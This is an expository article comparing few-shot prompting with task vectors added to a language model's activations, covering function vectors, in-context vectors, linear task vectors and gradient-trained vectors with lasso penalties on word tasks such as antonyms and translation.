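# Teaching a language model a task with an optimised activation vector, compared with prompting

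## Prompting, hidden activations and vectors added to them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. The same network can translate, summarise or supply opposites, so a user has to convey which task they want done. Users usually do this in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, by writing an instruction or placing a few solved examples before the question. Researchers have also found that they can leave the prompt unchanged and instead add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state while it is computing. With the right vector, the model answers with antonyms or French translations, although the prompt mentions neither. One way to find such a vector is to train it on a handful of input-output pairs by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small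 steps to reduce an error. The same pairs would also fit into a prompt, and it is not obvious that training a vector is the better use of them.

### How a transformer continues "hot:"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in the order in which they act. A model given the prompt "hot:" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens are most likely "hot" and the colon. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, which is the token's first activation. The list holds 4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B, the Meta model used for the main experiments in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

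The activations pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer contains attention heads (again 32) and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information between tokens. At the colon, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including the colon, forms the weighted sum of the activations at those positions, multiplies the sum by a matrix that the model learned in training, and adds the result to the colon's own activation. This is how information about "hot" gets to the colon at all. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, and it too adds its output to what is already there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the whole step for the last token as

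$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the only channel between components in different layers and at different positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. So if someone adds a number to the stream at layer 4, every later component that reads that position receives the altered total.

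After the last layer, only the activation at the colon, the prompt's last token, is used to predict the next word. A final matrix converts it into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The colon has this role because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full input. It also makes the last token the natural place to add a vector.

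A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, reports that language models often contain a single attention head that can turn a word into its opposite. The author took 54 pairs of opposites and computed, from the weights alone, which word each head would promote on receiving each of the 108 words. One head in Pythia-1b, a small research model, promoted the listed opposite for a little over 60% of them. Some of its errors were still reasonable opposites, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list had "quiet". The author found such heads in 11 of the 13 models examined, all of which had three billion parameters or fewer. The weights show what a head would do with a word, but not whether it attends to that word in a real prompt. When the author disabled heads one at a time in four models, the best-scoring antonym head was the most important head for the task in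 two of them. Still, it seems fair to say that a model given only "hot:" has the means to produce "cold", although nothing in the prompt indicates that an opposite is wanted.

### One task, posed four ways

The simplest way to pose the task is to send only "hot:". This is zero-shot prompting, and it works badly because a price, a definition or the name of a drink could all follow those characters. Todd and colleagues tested it on six simple word tasks, including antonyms, using only queries that a model had answered correctly when given ten examples. Without the examples, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) got 5.5% of the queries right and Llama 2 (70 billion) got 8.2%, so greater size hardly helps when the query doesn't specify the task.

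Few-shot prompting supplies what is missing through solved examples. A ten-shot prompt for the antonym task consists of ten solved pairs, such as "good:bad", followed by "hot:". The activation at the final colon can now depend on all ten pairs, and "cold" becomes a likely continuation. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues made the term common in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), their report on OpenAI's GPT-3. They stressed that the model's weights do not change, and left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), practitioners now often use the term only where the model appears to learn something new. For antonyms, it is much more likely that the model recognises the task, because opposites are common in ordinary text.

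The user can also describe the task in an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used instructions such as "Create an opposing term", which a large model had written after seeing solved examples. For each task, they kept the five instructions that worked best on further examples. Selecting instructions this way also requires labelled pairs, although an instruction may appear to need no data.

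"Zero-shot" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Brown and colleagues use it for prompts that contain an instruction but no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, with this kind of prompt, against 85.0 with examples. Todd and colleagues use it for prompts that contain only the query, which is a much weaker form of prompting. Their sense suits work on vectors better, because the vector has to supply everything the query leaves out.

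The fourth way keeps the bare "hot:" and adds a vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give the general form, in which $h$ is a token's activation at some middle layer:

$$h \rightarrow h + v$$

The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed activation. Im and Li study steering, which uses such vectors to push a model towards or away from a trait, such as readiness to refuse requests. Steering methods often add the vector again at every token the model generates. Nguyen and colleagues add theirs at the last token of the input, which for "hot:" is the colon.

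The vector $v$ is the same for "hot", "tall" and "north", so it cannot contain their answers, and the model must still compute each one. This is also why researchers add the vector at an early or middle layer. After the last layer, a fixed vector could do little more than raise the scores of the same few words for every query. If it is added earlier, later components can combine it with information about "hot". Nguyen and colleagues chose layer 4 of 32, and Todd and colleagues mostly worked about a third of the way through the layers. Todd and colleagues compute a function vector from the activations that a model produces while it reads few-shot prompts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues train an optimised vector to make the right answers more probable.

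### Text, activations and weights

Training fixes a model's weights, about eight billion numbers in Llama3-8B, and they are the same for every input. The model computes its activations afresh each time it runs, so a vector added to them can be undone by no longer adding it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training on examples. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompting as a change to the input, fine-tuning as a change to the weights, and steering as a change to the activations.

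| Method | What the model receives | What changes | Access the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | "hot:" | nothing | sending and receiving text |
| Ten-shot prompting | ten solved pairs, then "hot:" | the input | sending and receiving text |
| Written instruction | "Create an opposing term", then "hot:" | the input | sending and receiving text |
| Added vector | "hot:" | one token's activation at one layer | the model's activations, and gradients if the user trains the vector |
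| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | "hot:" | the weights or additions to them | the weights and gradients |

The boundary between the last two rows is a little artificial. Adding the same vector at every token of every input would be equivalent to adding one bias term to the layer, and a bias term is a weight. In practice, the optimised vector differs because it acts at a chosen position, acts only when someone switches it on, and is small. The LoRA version that Nguyen and colleagues trained for comparison had 53,248 adjustable numbers, thirteen times as many as their vector.

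Nguyen and colleagues name the need for access to a model's activations as the main limitation of their approach. Anyone can put ten word pairs into a commercial chatbot, but a service that only exchanges text doesn't let users add a vector to the model's activations. The method is therefore open only to people who run a model themselves and to the companies that own one.

Results also depend on whether the model is a base model, trained only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. Base models tend to be better at learning from demonstrations than at following instructions. Davidson and colleagues go further, holding that base models can already learn from demonstrations but need the further training to follow instructions. That is somewhat too strong, since GPT-3, a base model, did well on some tasks from an instruction alone, perhaps because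 a line like "Translate English to French: cheese =>" is itself a text with an obvious continuation. Instruction tuning can also lower scores when the prompt contains only demonstrations. Given a bare list of word pairs, an instruction-tuned model may respond with a sentence about the list, which a strict scoring rule will count as wrong even if it contains the right word.

Users can also combine examples with instructions. Davidson and colleagues identified the 20 attention heads that mattered most for each kind of prompt. In two Llama models with eight billion parameters, the two sets had only four heads in common. They take this as support for the common practice of using an instruction and examples together. Brown and colleagues also found that adding a description of the task to the examples improved performance. A prompt with ten example pairs can therefore work better if it also includes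 an instruction.

### Ten pairs, two uses

Nguyen and colleagues trained a vector on ten input-output pairs per task and compared it with a prompt that contained ten pairs. This comparison measures sample efficiency, or how much performance a method gets from a given number of labelled examples. Saving prompt space is a weak reason to use the vector here. An antonym pair with its colon and line break takes about four tokens, so ten pairs take around forty, and even GPT-3 in 2020 had room for 2,048. On tasks this small, the vector is worth training only if it gives better answers than the prompt.

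The tasks are four of the more than forty that Todd and colleagues assembled:

- Antonym: the model receives an English word and should return its opposite, as in "good" to "bad".
- Synonym: it should return a word with the same meaning, as in "spirited" to "fiery".
- English-French: it should translate the word into French, as in "hello" to "bonjour".
- English-German: it should translate the word into German, as in "dog" to "Hund".

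Nguyen and colleagues picked these four tasks because unoptimised vectors did poorly on them in Todd and colleagues' results. This choice leaves plenty of room for improvement and favours a new method over the older vectors. The data sets range from 2,398 antonym pairs to 5,154 English-German pairs, which is enough for testing. Todd and colleagues removed cognates from the translation sets so that a model can't score by repeating the English word with a small change.

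They also kept a single answer for each word. The original antonym data listed both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple", so one was removed. The usual measure, exact match, is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer, so a model that gives the other good antonym scores nothing for it. The problem is worse for synonyms, where "lively" could be an equally good answer for "spirited". A method can therefore raise its exact-match score by learning which of several good answers the data set uses, as well as by learning the task.

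A fair comparison between the prompt and the vector has to report three things. The first is the total number of labelled examples each method used, including those used for tuning. Im and Li tried six strengths for each steering vector on a validation set before scoring it on a separate test set. This is good practice, but the validation examples are labelled too. If someone trains a vector on ten examples and uses a hundred further pairs to choose its layer or strength, those pairs count towards the total, as do any examples used to tune a prompt's wording. In ratings they call indicative, Ostermann and colleagues place prompting among the most data-efficient ways to adapt a model and mark the evidence for optimised steering as mixed or insufficient.

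The comparison must also include accuracy on words that appear in neither the training pairs nor the prompt. With 4,096 adjustable numbers and only ten training pairs, gradient descent can find a vector that fits those pairs but few others. Nguyen and colleagues design their training method to address this risk.

Finally, it must report what happens on inputs unlike the examples. An easy test uses new words in the same "word:" format. A harder one changes the format, or puts the word inside a sentence, to check whether the vector still produces an opposite. The vector's effect on text where nobody wants an opposite is just as important. Ostermann and colleagues treat these as separate criteria, defining generalisation as success in settings absent from training and specificity as the absence of side effects on unrelated behaviour. A vector can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance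 if it turns every word into its opposite.

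## Task vectors extracted from few-shot prompts

When a model processes ten antonym pairs and then "hot:", the activation at the final colon has to depend on both the task and the word. In October 2023, two groups, one of them Todd and colleagues, tested whether they could separate the task information from the word and move it into another prompt. They copied activations from a run on few-shot prompts, inserted them into a run on a query without examples, and checked whether the model now performed the task. Success in this test is stronger evidence than a pattern in the activations, because it shows that the copied activations affect the answer.

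### Replacing a single activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran the simpler experiment. In their prompts an arrow separates input from output, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They suspected that the early layers compress the examples into one vector at the last arrow and that the later layers apply this vector to the query:

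$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the set of examples, $x$ the query, $\theta(S)$ the vector, and $f$ the work of the later layers.

An ordinary run can't test this idea, because the activation at the last arrow may already contain information about "Corn" and the later layers can still attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore took $\theta$ from a prompt that ended in a different query, "Plum →", so that it contained no information about "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and patched the arrow's activation at a chosen layer, meaning they replaced it with $\theta$. From that layer on, the model could use only "Corn" and $\theta$.

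They tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers and on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the layer on a development set. With the vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, whereas queries alone gave 10 to 20%. LLaMA 13B got 74% of antonyms right with the vector, 80% with examples in the prompt and 19% with neither. For English to French, the figures were 70%, 84% and 15%. Small models lost more accuracy on translation. Pythia 2.8B scored 60% with examples and 28% with the vector.

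Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and patched in a vector from another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts like "go → going", the model produced the "-ing" form for 95% of verbs. With two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers rely mostly on this one activation, even when the prompt contains contradictory examples. The vector also depends little on which examples it came from. When they extracted fifty vectors per task, each from a different prompt, the vectors clustered by task.

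Whether a single vector would be enough for longer answers, or for something like arithmetic reasoning, remained open.

### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues used a similar vector, but added it to the model's activations instead of overwriting them. They averaged the last token's activation at layer 12 of GPT-J over a set of antonym prompts, then added the average at the same layer while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. GPT-J then gave the right antonym for 24.3% of words. Over six tasks, the method's average accuracy was only 9.5%, against 5.5% with no vector.

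That result is much weaker than the one Hendel and colleagues got from patching, probably in part because the vector was added to the existing activation instead of overwriting it. An activation from a few-shot prompt holds everything the model has computed at that token, and much of this is unrelated to the task. Adding the activation adds the unrelated information too.

Todd and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the activation that carry the task. They searched among the attention heads, since these move information from the examples to the last token. Their procedure has five steps:

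1. Run the model on 100 correct ten-shot prompts for task $t$, and average the output of each head at the last token. Write $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for the average of head $j$ in layer $\ell$.
2. Take further ten-shot prompts and shuffle their answers, so that "good" might go with "short" and "tall" with "bad". The layout and the words survive, but the prompt no longer demonstrates antonyms.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, patch in the average for one head, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

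$$f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average this rise over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over many tasks (18 for GPT-J), and rank the heads by the result.
5. Add up the averages of the highest-ranked heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$, to get the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Summing the heads' outputs is a natural choice because every head already adds its output to the residual stream. The function vector adds the total at a single layer. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average. When the model processes a normal few-shot prompt, the selected heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, such as "bad" in "good:bad". Because the ranking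 averages over tasks, the same heads are used for antonyms and translation, and only their average outputs differ.

Function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Accuracy with the vectors was higher still on prompts with shuffled examples, where GPT-J went from 39.1% to 90.8%. This is probably because shuffled examples still show the model the layout and the kind of word that should come next. If so, the vector conveys the relation between input and output better than it conveys the form of the answer, while an ordinary few-shot prompt supplies both.

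The test queries are again only those that the model answers correctly with the ten-shot prompt. That prompt would therefore score 100% on them, so the vector can't beat it, and the 57.5% is the share of the prompt's successes that the vector recovered. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment on all queries and found similar accuracy, with slight drops on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't seem to have raised the vector's score much.

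Scores also vary widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the scores for individual tasks, which average slightly below 57.5%, range from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities. The vector scores 48.2% on antonyms and 44.7% on English-French, so on both tasks it fails on more than half of the queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

Antonyms show that a function vector can't work by simply moving one word's representation onto another's. Suppose that adding $v$ to the representation of "hot" gave that of "cold". Antonyms run both ways, so adding $v$ to the representation of "cold" would have to give that of "hot". Adding $v$ twice would then change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero. But the antonym vector is not zero and does produce antonyms, so the layers after it must be doing something more complex than adding an offset.

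### What extraction costs in labelled pairs

Extracting a function vector takes far more labelled pairs than the ten in a ten-shot prompt. The averages used to build it come from 100 prompts per task, each containing ten solved pairs and a query. Todd and colleagues kept only prompts whose query the model answered correctly, so they needed a label for the query too. Each task therefore has 1,100 places for labelled pairs. Some tasks must repeat pairs, since the data set of capital cities has only 197, but the antonym set is large enough to fill most of the places with different pairs.

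Choosing the heads takes another 25 shuffled prompts for each task, or 450 prompts over the 18 tasks in GPT-J. A new task can reuse these heads but would still need its own averages. Those could probably be computed from fewer labelled pairs, since the same eleven pairs can fill many different prompts in different orders. The published accuracy, though, is not evidence that the function vector is sample-efficient, because the vector used about a hundred times as many labelled example slots as the ten-shot prompt and recovered a little over half of the prompt's successes in GPT-J.

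Hendel and colleagues' method needs fewer resources because it extracts the vector from a single few-shot prompt, though it also needs a development set to choose the layer.

### In-context vectors

Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced a third kind of extracted vector, the in-context vector, in 2023. The user supplies pairs of texts, one without the wanted property and one with it, and computes a common direction from the differences between the model's activations on the two texts in each pair. The user then adds this direction at every layer and token, with an adjustable strength.

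*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested in-context vectors and function vectors on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors scored higher on all four word tasks, which included antonyms and synonyms. On capitalising a word, the model scored 28.8% without help, 66.5% with an in-context vector and 97.1% with a function vector. Function vectors did better even though Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength and number of examples for each in-context vector, but not for function vectors. In-context vectors were also sensitive to the form of the contrast pairs. With pairs in Liu and colleagues' original form, the model scored only 25.9% on capitalisation.

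The order reversed on two style tasks. In the task of continuing a negative review in a positive tone, an in-context vector raised success from 23.8% to 86.5%, while a function vector lowered it to 15.4%. This in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive, and a gentler version that preserved fluency changed the tone somewhat less. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors do well where a few attention heads have a large effect on the right answer, as with capital cities, and badly where no such heads exist. They concluded that neither vector can generally replace in-context learning, although their baseline was the model with no examples in its prompt.

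### Linear task vectors

All of these methods collect activations from a prompt and hope that the result will act like the prompt. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turned the hope into a quantity that one can measure. For each query $x$, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels when it has the examples in its prompt with those it gives when it has the vector:

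$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The term inside the brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the vector run gives less probability to labels that were likely in the few-shot run. Computing it doesn't require the correct answers to the queries. Across four older kinds of vector, four classification tasks and two models, a smaller distance went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations had an absolute value above 0.6.

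Kwon and colleagues then designed a vector to make the distance small. Let $h^{0}$ be the activation at the last token after the final layer when the model has only the query, and $h^{S}$ the same activation when the examples come first. The ideal vector for a query is the difference $h^{S} - h^{0}$, but computing it would mean running the prompt. So they predict it from $h^{0}$ with a matrix $W$, which they fit on 256 unlabelled queries by ridge regression:

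$$W^{*} = \arg\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{256} \big\|(h^{S}_i - h^{0}_i) - W h^{0}_i\big\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The second term penalises large entries in $W$, because 256 queries alone could not determine its millions of numbers. The equation has an exact solution, so gradient descent is unnecessary. Kwon and colleagues also prove that a small squared error in the activations guarantees a small distance $d$. For a new query, they compute $h^{0}$ and add the linear task vector $W^{*}h^{0}$.

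This is a task vector only in a loose sense, because each query gets a different vector and the method stores a matrix with almost 17 million entries, for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. A fixed vector in the same place averaged 55.7% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, below the 63.5% of zero-shot prompting. Fixed vectors can do better at an earlier layer, because a fixed vector needs later layers to process it. Hendel and colleagues' fixed vector, patched in at an earlier layer, scored 70.8% on the same tasks.

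The tests cover eight classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic or film reviews by sentiment, with up to thirty examples per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its third column shows the result for the earlier extracted vector that did best on each model.

| Model | Zero-shot | Best earlier extracted vector | Linear task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.43 | 68.25 | 71.19 | 75.94 |
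| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.15 | 70.22 | 79.46 | 82.97 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.48 | 70.75 | 75.46 | 82.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.15 | 69.76 | 77.62 | 84.74 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.70 | 76.01 | 79.57 | 85.84 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2% (meaning percentage points) over earlier vectors, but this is the average over tasks on one model, LLaMA-2-13B. On the other four models the gain is between 2.9 and 7.9 points. Function vectors did worst or nearly worst in this comparison, but each was built from only ten attention heads, whereas Todd and colleagues had used 20 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Llama 2 13B.

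Few-shot prompting beat the linear task vector on all five models, by 3.5 to 7.2 points, but the vector is faster. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a query took 0.023 seconds with the vector and 0.224 seconds with the examples in the prompt. Fitting $W$ took about 43 seconds, so the method starts to save time after roughly 210 queries. The saving matters mainly for long prompts like these.

Longer outputs were harder for the vector. On English-to-French sentence translation, it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 28.4 to 30.5, while examples in the prompt raised it to 35.7.

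### Inheriting the prompt's mistakes

The distance $d$ is zero when the model predicts exactly what it would have predicted with the examples in its prompt. A perfect linear task vector would therefore match few-shot accuracy and give the same wrong answers. The fitting cannot correct these because the 256 queries have no labels. As expected, more flexible mappings came closer to the prompt's accuracy without exceeding it. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the matrix scored 75.2%, a two-layer neural network 77.7%, a 16-layer network 79.4% and the prompt 82.7%.

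Other work on extracted vectors also compares them with few-shot prompting. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed if its performance is close to few-shot performance and better than zero-shot. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, there is little reason to expect the vector to contain more information about the task than the examples do.

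Kwon and colleagues' experiment with two models of different sizes shows the inheritance most clearly. They fitted a mapping that adjusts the output scores of Qwen-2.5-7B to match those of Qwen-2.5-72B when the larger model has about ten examples in its prompt. This works because the two models share a vocabulary. The small model's average rose from 73.6% with its own linear task vector to 80.0% with the transfer. On Subj, a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the large model scored 95.8% with few-shot prompting, and the transfer raised the small model from 66.5% to 90.2%. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, the large model did worse than the small one with few-shot prompting, and the transfer lowered the small model from 84.3% to 71.2%. With the same number of examples in its own prompt, the small model averaged 80.6%, slightly more than with the transfer.

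A vector extracted from a few-shot prompt usually performs no better than the prompt, though it sometimes does by chance. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, Pythia 12B named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 76% of the time with examples and 96% with the vector. Function vectors have a slightly better chance of exceeding the prompt, because correct answers are used in choosing the attention heads. But each head's contribution is still an average of what the model computed while reading prompts, and when the prompt works badly there is usually little to extract. LLaMA 13B named the previous letter correctly only half the time with examples, and 34% of the time with the vector.

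Training on labels can raise a vector's accuracy above this limit. On Subj, LLaMA-2-7B scored 54.5% with examples in its prompt, hardly better than guessing, and 50.3% with the linear task vector. Kwon and colleagues also tested I2CL, an earlier method that adds extracted vectors at every layer, and trained its scaling coefficients on labelled examples, as its inventors had intended. I2CL scored 81.6% on Subj and averaged 77.3% over all eight tasks on this model, which beat the few-shot prompt in both cases. Its vectors still came from the model's activations on examples, but the training compared the model's answers with the correct labels instead of with the answers it gave when prompted.

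## How an optimised vector is trained

I2CL only scales extracted vectors, but gradient descent can set every number in a vector from scratch. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimised vectors this way in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, despite the word "extracting" in the title. They did this a year before Hendel and colleagues took their first task vector from a prompt.

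### One vector for one sentence

Subramani and colleagues wanted GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, to produce a sentence of their choice without any prompt. They used a version with 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a sentence with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they looked for the vector $z$ that makes the sentence most probable:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

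Training starts with random values for the 768 numbers in $z$ and adds $z$ to GPT-2's activations at a chosen layer. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output, then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the sentence's probability. The training procedure moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process. GPT-2's weights stay the same throughout.

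To test a finished vector, researchers gave GPT-2 only a marker for the start of a text, added the vector, and let the model pick the most probable token at each step. The 256 target sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. With the vector added at layer 6, the output matched the targets perfectly, for a BLEU score of 100. Adding it there at the first token alone gave 99.8. The score fell to 34.0 when the vector was added at the input embeddings, and to 6.7 when it was added just before the final matrix. The 6.7 is unsurprising because a fixed vector there favours the same words at every step.

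Subramani and colleagues calculate that such a vector takes 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, while a text of 128 words takes about 896 bytes as plain characters, so the vector has a lot of room for memorising. They therefore repeated the experiment with random tokens and with real sentences whose tokens they had shuffled. GPT-2 reproduced shuffled sentences less well than real ones, and random tokens worst of all. So the vectors rely on what the model has learned about English, but they can also store a fair amount of arbitrary detail about their training text.

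Subramani and colleagues also put trained vectors in front of the input, as if they were extra tokens. One vector gave a BLEU score of 81.7, and the score levelled off at about 98.6 with ten or more. For this purpose, a single vector inside the network did better than fifty at the input. The result is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, since a user writing one could simply ask for the sentence.

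### From a sentence to a task

A vector for antonyms has to work with many queries, and each has a different answer. The training loop changes only slightly:

1. Freeze the weights, choose a layer $\ell$, and set the vector $\Delta$ to zero or to small random numbers.
2. Run the model on "hot:", adding $\Delta$ to the last token's activation at layer $\ell$.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of "cold" as the loss.
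4. Do the same for the other pairs and average the losses.
5. Backpropagate the average loss to $\Delta$, which gives one derivative for each of its numbers.
6. Subtract a small multiple of these derivatives from $\Delta$, and go back to step 2.

The loss is zero when the model assigns the right answer a probability of one, 0.69 when the probability is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. A pair that the model gets badly wrong therefore strongly affects the average.

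Backpropagation has to pass through every layer above $\ell$, but the computation below layer $\ell$ is the same in every round. The activations of all tokens before the last one also stay the same, because those tokens cannot attend to it. A program can compute both once and reuse them.

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) use this loss to train their task vector. When an answer has several tokens, they average the tokens' log-probabilities. Other researchers train vectors on preferred and rejected answers instead of single correct ones.

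Nguyen and colleagues add two penalties to the average loss. For $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a layer with $H$ attention heads, the objective is

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathbb{R}^{D}} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \Delta) \;+\; \gamma\,\|\Delta\|_1 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\Delta_h\|_2$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the part of the vector that belongs to head $h$. In Llama3-8B, $D$ is 4,096, made up of 32 heads with 128 numbers each. The term with $\gamma$ is the lasso penalty and the term with $\lambda$ is the group-lasso penalty. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 0.01.

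### Why ten pairs need a penalty

Ten training pairs can't determine the 4,096 entries of $\Delta$. A small $\Delta$ changes the log-probability of the $i$-th answer by roughly $g_i \cdot \Delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that log-probability. Requiring a certain improvement on each pair therefore gives ten linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the ten gradients are linearly independent, the solutions form a space of 4,086 dimensions. All these vectors do equally well on the training pairs, but they may have very different effects on "tall" or "north".

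In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) faced a similar shortage of data when they tried to make models more truthful. Their activations also had 4,096 numbers, and they had fewer than ten sample answers per question. They compensated by combining what they learned from each question with a direction computed from all the questions. Someone with ten antonym pairs has no other data of this kind, so Nguyen and colleagues restrict the vector instead.

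The lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of all the numbers in $\Delta$. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, a number in a head that is already in use stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the average loss at a rate of more than 0.01 per unit. The penalty therefore zeroes the numbers that reduce the loss only slightly, which are also the most likely to do so by chance.

The group-lasso penalty adds up the lengths of the heads' parts. Suppose that $\Delta$ has only two non-zero numbers, 3 and 4. If both belong to the same head, the sum is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If they belong to different heads, it is $3 + 4 = 7$. The lasso sum is 7 either way. Because the group penalty is smaller when the non-zero numbers are concentrated in few heads, the best vector usually leaves many heads unchanged. Plain gradient descent tends to leave the unwanted numbers close to zero, so an optimiser that explicitly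 sets them to zero is needed to get exact zeros.

Todd and colleagues needed only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, so it is reasonable to guess that the task information belongs in a few heads. Favouring a few heads doesn't guarantee that the vector won't memorise, however. Ten well-placed numbers are generally enough to solve ten linear equations, so a very sparse vector could still fit only the training pairs. The penalties also keep the vector small, which limits how much it can change the model's behaviour.

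### Head outputs and the residual stream

The group penalty requires each number in $\Delta$ to belong to a particular head. The heads' outputs meet this requirement until the layer multiplies them by a learned output matrix $W^O$. Each of the 32 heads produces 128 numbers, which the layer joins end to end into one list of 4,096. Multiplying this list by $W^O$ makes each number a mixture of contributions from all the heads, and the layer then adds the result to the residual stream.

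Todd and colleagues point out that one can cut $W^O$ into one block per head and write the same result as a sum:

$$\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \dots, \mathrm{head}_H)\,W^O = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}_j\, W^O_j$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the joined list therefore adds the fixed vector $\Delta W^O$ to the residual stream. Jiang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Nguyen and colleagues' paper, define a layer's activation as the joined list. The group penalty makes it likely that Nguyen and colleagues also add their vector to the joined list. Yang and colleagues add theirs directly to the residual stream.

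In Llama3-8B, $W^O$ is a square matrix. If it is invertible, every shift of the residual stream corresponds to exactly one shift of the joined list, so the same shifts are possible in both places. But a vector with many zeros in the joined list will usually have none after multiplication by $W^O$, so the same penalties lead to different vectors in the two places. Gradient descent also takes a different path, which matters if training stops early.

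A vector added to the head outputs at layer 4 also acts slightly earlier than one added after the layer, so it still passes through that layer's feed-forward network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a related question using vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer's attention step reached a mean accuracy of 38.8%, matching one that went through the whole layer. Llama3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so skipping the attention step didn't reduce accuracy, at least near the end of these models.

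### "Hot" and "cold" at the final layer

A model with two words and two-number activations is small enough to train by hand. Suppose that the vector acts after the last layer, where only the conversion into word scores remains. The activation for the query "hot" is $(1, 0)$. The output direction for the word "hot" is $(1, 0)$ and the one for "cold" is $(0, 1)$. A word's score is the product of its direction with the activation, so "hot" scores 1 and "cold" scores 0. The softmax function then gives

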